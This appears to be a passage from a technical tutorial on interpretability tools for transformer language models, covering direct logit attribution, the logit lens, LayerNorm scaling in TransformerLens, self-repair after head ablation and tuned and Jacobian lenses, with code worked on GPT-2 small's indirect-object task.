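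The current code can project with or without b_U. `model.unembed(states)` includes b_U and is the right choice for reproducing the model's predictions. `states @ model.W_U` omits it and needs folded weights because, as TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%* shows, the final norm of an unfolded model also applies its learned biases. As a side effect of the change, `accumulated_resid(apply_ln=True)` followed by `model.unembed` now gives correct lens readings on an unfolded model, but `logit_attrs` on the same cache gives wrong scores, so a good lens curve is not evidence that the attribution scores are right.

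Other tools may need unfolded weights. Tuned Lens, a library that trains a correction for each layer's lens reading, applies the final norm itself, so its tutorial loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False`.

Both readings are available from the same cache:

```python
direction = model.W_U[:, right] - model.W_U[:, wrong]

states = cache.accumulated_resid(incl_mid=True, pos_slice=-1)
running_total = cache.logit_attrs(states, right, wrong, pos_slice=-1)

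normed = cache.accumulated_resid(incl_mid=True, pos_slice=-1, apply_ln=True)
lens = normed @ direction
```

`running_total` uses the cached scale and `lens` uses the recomputed one. They agree at the last state, where the two scales are the same. A small bug makes the second call fail after `remove_batch_dim()`, because combining `apply_ln=True` with `pos_slice=-1` leaves a single vector per state and the code then tries to remove an axis that does not exist. Keeping the batch axis avoids this.

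### The indirect-object demo

The library's demo combines these steps on GPT-2 small. It uses each of four sentence templates, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, … gave the bag to", twice, once with each name as the giver. The right answer is always the other name. All eight prompts have 15 tokens, including the start marker, so position −1 is the last word in each. Prompts of different lengths would need padding on the left. `answer_tokens` is an 8 × 2 tensor with the right name in the first column and the wrong one in the second.

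TransformerLens writes out the dot products by hand in the notebook, but `logit_attrs` does the same calculation:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(model.to_tokens(prompts, prepend_bos=True))
right, wrong = answer_tokens[:, 0], answer_tokens[:, 1]

stack, labels = cache.decompose_resid(pos_slice=-1, return_labels=True)
scores = cache.logit_attrs(stack, right, wrong, pos_slice=-1)   # [26, 8]
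layer_scores = scores.mean(dim=1)
print(layer_scores.sum())                                       # 3.552
```

The model's logit differences on the eight prompts range from 1.720 to 5.767. The scores leave out b_U, yet their total matches the model's mean of 3.552, because the paired prompts cancel the bias of about 1 logit towards "John". When "Mary" is right, this bias lowers the logit difference by 1, and when "John" is right it raises it by 1. The first pair of prompts works out like this:

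| Right answer | Model's logit difference | Part from b_U | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 3.337 | about −1 | about 4.34 |
| John | 3.202 | about +1 | about 2.20 |
| Mean | 3.270 | 0 | 3.270 |

The scores miss the logit difference by about 1 on each prompt alone, but the errors cancel exactly over the pair. If a component favours one name by the same amount on every prompt, that preference cancels too. Such preferences can be large, as in the last pair, where the logit difference is 2.601 when the answer is "Martin" and 5.767 when it is "Amy". Dropping one prompt from a pair, or looking at prompts one at a time, leaves these preferences in the scores.

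The notebook's lens curve has 25 points, jumping at attention layer 9 and falling afterwards. The curve is a running total of attribution scores, because the notebook calls `apply_ln_to_stack` directly and so uses the cached scale. The notebook describes the curve as simulating the deletion of all later layers, but deleting them would also change the scale. Recomputing the scale would leave the flat stretch before layer 7 unchanged, because on any one prompt a logit difference of zero is zero under either scale, but it would change the size of the jump and of the later fall.

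The layer scores also show that the MLPs contribute little. The notebook finds this plausible, since the task is mostly about moving the right name to the end of the sentence, and moving information is what attention does. Splitting by head takes two more calls:

```python
heads, head_labels = cache.stack_head_results(pos_slice=-1, return_labels=True)
head_scores = cache.logit_attrs(heads, right, wrong, pos_slice=-1).mean(dim=1)
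for i in head_scores.abs().argsort(descending=True)[:6]:
    print(head_labels[i], head_scores[i].item())
```

Averaging over the prompts first leaves one number per head, so the index can only refer to a head and the mistake in the "chicken" example can't occur. The four heads already named stand out, L9H6 and L9H9 with positive scores and L10H7 and L11H10 with negative ones. According to the notebook, L10H7 makes the wrong name seven times more likely. That corresponds to a score of about −1.9, since the natural logarithm of 7 is 1.95. The size of this one head's negative effect is more than half the model's final margin.

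Going down to neurons requires some care with the directions. `project_output_onto` accepts one direction or a matrix of directions and applies all of them to every prompt, whereas here each prompt has its own. With a matrix of eight directions, the scores that match each prompt with its own names lie on a diagonal:

```python
D = model.W_U[:, right] - model.W_U[:, wrong]                   # [768, 8]
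all_scores = cache.get_full_resid_decomposition(
    pos_slice=-1, apply_ln=True, project_output_onto=D
)                                                              # [37011, 8, 8]
all_scores = all_scores.diagonal(dim1=1, dim2=2)                # [37011, 8]
```

Here `apply_ln=True` is correct, because the call already includes the dot product and `logit_attrs` plays no part. Without it, the result would be raw dot products that nobody has divided by s. The code can project first and scale afterwards because, with s fixed, centring and division are both linear. For a neuron with activation a and output weights w, and a direction p, it computes

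(a / s) × (w · p − mean(w) × sum(p))

which equals the score from centring the neuron's whole 768-number vector first.

The notebook then plots the attention patterns of the three highest and three lowest heads on the first prompt. Both groups attend from the last word to "Mary", the right answer, but they push the output in opposite directions. The patterns suggest that the positive heads copy the name they attend to. However, a head can also pick up information that earlier layers have moved to that position, so confirming the copying requires intervening on the heads themselves.

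## How far the scores can be trusted

A component's score from `logit_attrs` can be much larger than the drop in the logit when that component is removed. In the two-vector example, b's score is 0.707, but removing b and running LayerNorm again lowers the logit by 0.145, from 2.828 to 2.683. This drop is b's direct effect, and it is about a fifth of b's score.

The difference comes from the division. Without b the stream is shorter, so LayerNorm divides by 2.236 instead of 2.828, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula for this, although they use the term "direct effect" for the share. If s is the divisor before the removal and s′ the divisor after it, then, leaving out b_U,

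change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit − (s/s′) × share

For b, s/s′ is 1.265 and the two terms are +0.749 and −0.894. For a, the same calculation gives a direct effect of 0.828, while its share is 2.121. The two shares add up to the logit, but the two direct effects total only 0.973, so direct effects can't be used to break down the logit.

### The cached scale and its error

The justification for the cached scale in TransformerLens is that the divisor depends on the whole stream, so a single component changes it little. That is usually true of one attention head among 144, and the two-vector example is extreme. But the divisor rescales the whole logit, so even a small change in it can matter as much as a head's share. Rushing and Nanda point out that if s/s′ is 1.02 and two tokens are 10 logits apart, the rescaling alone moves them another 0.2 logits apart. A head with a share of 0.2 in that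 difference would then have a direct effect of almost zero.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in these scores for GPT-2 small. They compared each attention head's share of the correct next token's logit with the head's direct effect on that logit, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

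The same measurement gave an error of exactly zero on a GPT-2 small without LayerNorm's division. To make this model, the researchers fine-tuned the original on web text and replaced the standard deviation in one LayerNorm after another with a fixed average, training further after each replacement so the model could recover. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but intact LayerNorms had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

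The zero error follows from the algebra, because removing a component subtracts exactly its share when the divisor is constant. The 49% error is more informative, but it applies to the logits of single tokens in one small model. The rescaling term multiplies whichever score is measured, so a logit difference will have a different error. Removing LayerNorm also changes the models' behavior slightly. It adds at most 0.1 to the cross-entropy loss on filtered test text, but it makes the models overconfident, so findings from them still need checking on the originals.

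John Hewitt makes a broader objection in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He accepts that the stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but asks what it is linear with respect to. If you add a vector v to the stream after layer 5, the state after layer 10 doesn't simply shift by v, because the layers in between receive different inputs and write different vectors. He also notes that the same kind of sum describes a network without residual connections, if the last layer's output has a weight of one and all the others have a weight of zero.

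Both arguments hold, but for different operations. The library's defence covers removing a vector from the final stream, when every layer has already run and only LayerNorm can still adjust to the change. Hewitt grants that the predictions are log-linear in the last layer. His objection applies to removing a head partway through the run, or to reading a middle state through the final unembedding. His comparison with a network without residual connections is a weaker objection to attribution. In such a network, the whole logit would be attributed to the last layer, whereas in a transformer a vector written in block 0 is still a term in the final sum.

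### Heads that erase other heads' output

That early term may have little net effect, because a later layer can add its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Nanda trained. They measured erasure with the projection ratio

PR(x, c) = (x · c) / |c|²

where c is a component's output and x is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains all of c, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing is left in c's direction.

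Across 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head L0H2's output stayed near 1 until the end of block 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention layer of block 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output and together removed a median of 91% of it. To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the stream used to compute their value vectors. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output.

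When later heads erase L0H2's output, attribution gives L0H2 a large positive score and the later heads large negative ones. The total is correct, but L0H2's score alone is misleading. When Janiak and colleagues scored each head's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts to bring out the problem. One, about something in a cupboard, ends "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly continues with "bottom". Attribution gives L0H2 a large score for preferring "bottom" to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score hardly changed, while the scores of other high-scoring heads changed a lot. L0H2 therefore favours "bottom" whatever the text is about. They picked the four tokens because their directions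 line up with L0H2's output, so the prompts show that attribution can mislead but not how often it does.

### What happens when a head is removed

Erasure also complicates experiments that remove heads. If a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7, then removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda study such compensation under the name self-repair, which they define as

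self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's share

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measures self-repair, which is how much later components compensate when a head's output is replaced. It replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. If a head has a share of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, replacing the output of a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

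LayerNorm accounts for part of the self-repair, as it did for a and b. For each head, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens on which its share was largest, and limited LayerNorm's contribution on each token to between 0 and 100% of that share. The contribution averaged around 30% of the share in many layers. Their discussion also describes this as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they advise treating the figure as a rough indication. Neurons that stop erasing account for another part of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's share in over 40% of the cases they examined.

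In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, including L9H6 and L9H9. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined share of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response does support the answer. With the LayerNorm divisors also held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their gain in importance, so LayerNorm is not the main cause of that gain. Ablation alone would suggest that the three copying heads hardly matter, and attribution on the intact model would reveal little about how important the backups can become.

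In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that opposition to a signal already exists in the intact model and that removing the signal releases it, rather than switching on a backup. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false, they gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in one or two key neurons instead of deleting it. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these pushed against the signal. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't refute the earlier 30%, because the two percentages have different denominators. The interventions also differ, since removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, which reversing a neuron's signal need not do.

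A share can also predict the result of an ablation fairly well in one model and badly in a smaller model of the same family. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used TransformerLens and the cached scale to remove copying heads from six Pythia models. For heads with a combined share of 0.5 logits, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, more than made up the loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its original logit difference, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.38. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the answer, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small, supplied 0.32 of this by subtracting less, LayerNorm supplied 0.14, and other heads and MLPs supplied the remaining 0.51.

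### Why early states may be hard to read

The logit lens has a separate problem, because training fits the unembedding to finished states. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues give several reasons why unfinished ones may not fit:

- The later layers write vectors whose average is not zero. The lens replaces them with zero, so it leaves out something like a bias term that the model relies on.
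- A few coordinates with very high variance appear at particular depths. In Pythia-12B, two of them first appear in layer 4.
- Even without these coordinates, the statistics of the hidden states drift from layer to layer.

The logit lens can give badly skewed results. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which is one reason the curves in the TransformerLens notebook are readable.

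The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. It replaces the state h with Ah + b before the final norm and unembedding, where A and b are trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This lowers the error and the skew. However, a good match doesn't show that the model has already computed the answer at that layer, because the correction may have learned which answers usually follow from such a state.

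The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, takes its correction from the model's own derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define a matrix for each layer ℓ as

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The matrix J_ℓ measures how a small change to the state at position t would change the final states at that position and later ones, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. The lens multiplies the state by J_ℓ before the final norm and unembedding. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

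To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts on which the model has to work out a concept that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes through "Mars" on the way to answering "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". Their two main comparisons rank the lenses in different orders:

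| Lens | Correction to the state | Finding intermediate concepts | Matching the next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | second | second at most depths |
| Tuned | Ah + b, trained on the final prediction | third | first |
| Jacobian | J_ℓ h, from average derivatives | first | third at most depths |

In an independent test, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at none of 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 1 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the difference was negligible. But this comparison measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also rank the Jacobian lens last on that measure. It did not look for intermediate concepts, so it leaves their main claim untested on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because its definition includes effects on later positions.

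*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) provides some support from another architecture, models that run the same layers repeatedly. The Jacobian lens failed on these models at first and worked only with a different target state. With that target, changing the models' states along the lens's directions altered their answers as predicted. For next-token predictions in GPT-2, the logit lens is still the sensible choice.

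### Checks

The LayerNorm error is the easiest to remove, because the direct effect needs no second run of the model. With `heads` from `stack_head_results(pos_slice=-1)` and the matrix `D` of logit-difference directions from the neuron example, the following code gives the direct effects of all 144 heads:

```python
final = cache["resid_post", model.cfg.n_layers - 1][:, -1]     # [8, 768]

def score(x):
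    x = x - x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    x = x / (x.pow(2).mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True) + 1e-5).sqrt()
    return (x * D.T).sum(dim=-1)

direct = score(final) - score(final - heads)                  # [144, 8]
```

The code assumes folded weights. If a head's score differs widely from its direct effect, much of the score comes from the fixed divisor. The calculation cannot detect self-repair because it reuses the later layers' outputs from the original run.

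Activation patching lets them respond. It replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt and runs the rest of the model again. In the demo, each prompt's partner is a good source for the replacement:

```python
tokens = model.to_tokens(prompts, prepend_bos=True)
other = cache["z", 9, "attn"][[1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6]]

def patch(z, hook):
    z[:, -1, 6] = other[:, -1, 6]        # head 6, last position
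    return z

patched = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", patch)]
)
```

L9H6 now receives the activation that supports the wrong name. If nothing else responded, the mean logit difference would fall by about twice the head's mean score, because the patch removes the head's support for the right name and adds similar support for the wrong one. A smaller fall suggests that later layers or LayerNorm compensated. Holding particular later heads at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did, shows which ones are responsible. A larger fall suggests that later components use the head's output, an effect its score does not include.

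Replacing the activation with zeros is simpler but disturbs the model more. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeros reduced the LayerNorm divisor on every token where the head's share was large, while activations from other text reduced it on 91% of those tokens. Attribution patching, an approximation based on gradients, is faster. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make it more accurate, so its errors must come mostly from other nonlinearities. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small without the approximation takes only 144 short runs.

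Neither check shows whether a head is responding to the prompt or has a fixed preference like L0H2's. To distinguish the two, Janiak and colleagues recommend varied prompts with different correct answers. A fixed preference for "bottom" over "top" gives a positive score when "bottom" is right and a negative one when "top" is right, so it cancels out in an average over equal numbers of each kind of prompt but is clear in the individual scores.

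A component's score depends on which incorrect token the correct one is compared with. In the sentence about the milk, "Mary" can be scored against "John", against "the", and against a name that doesn't occur in the sentence. A component that scores well only against "John" is lowering the logit of "John" rather than raising the logit of "Mary".
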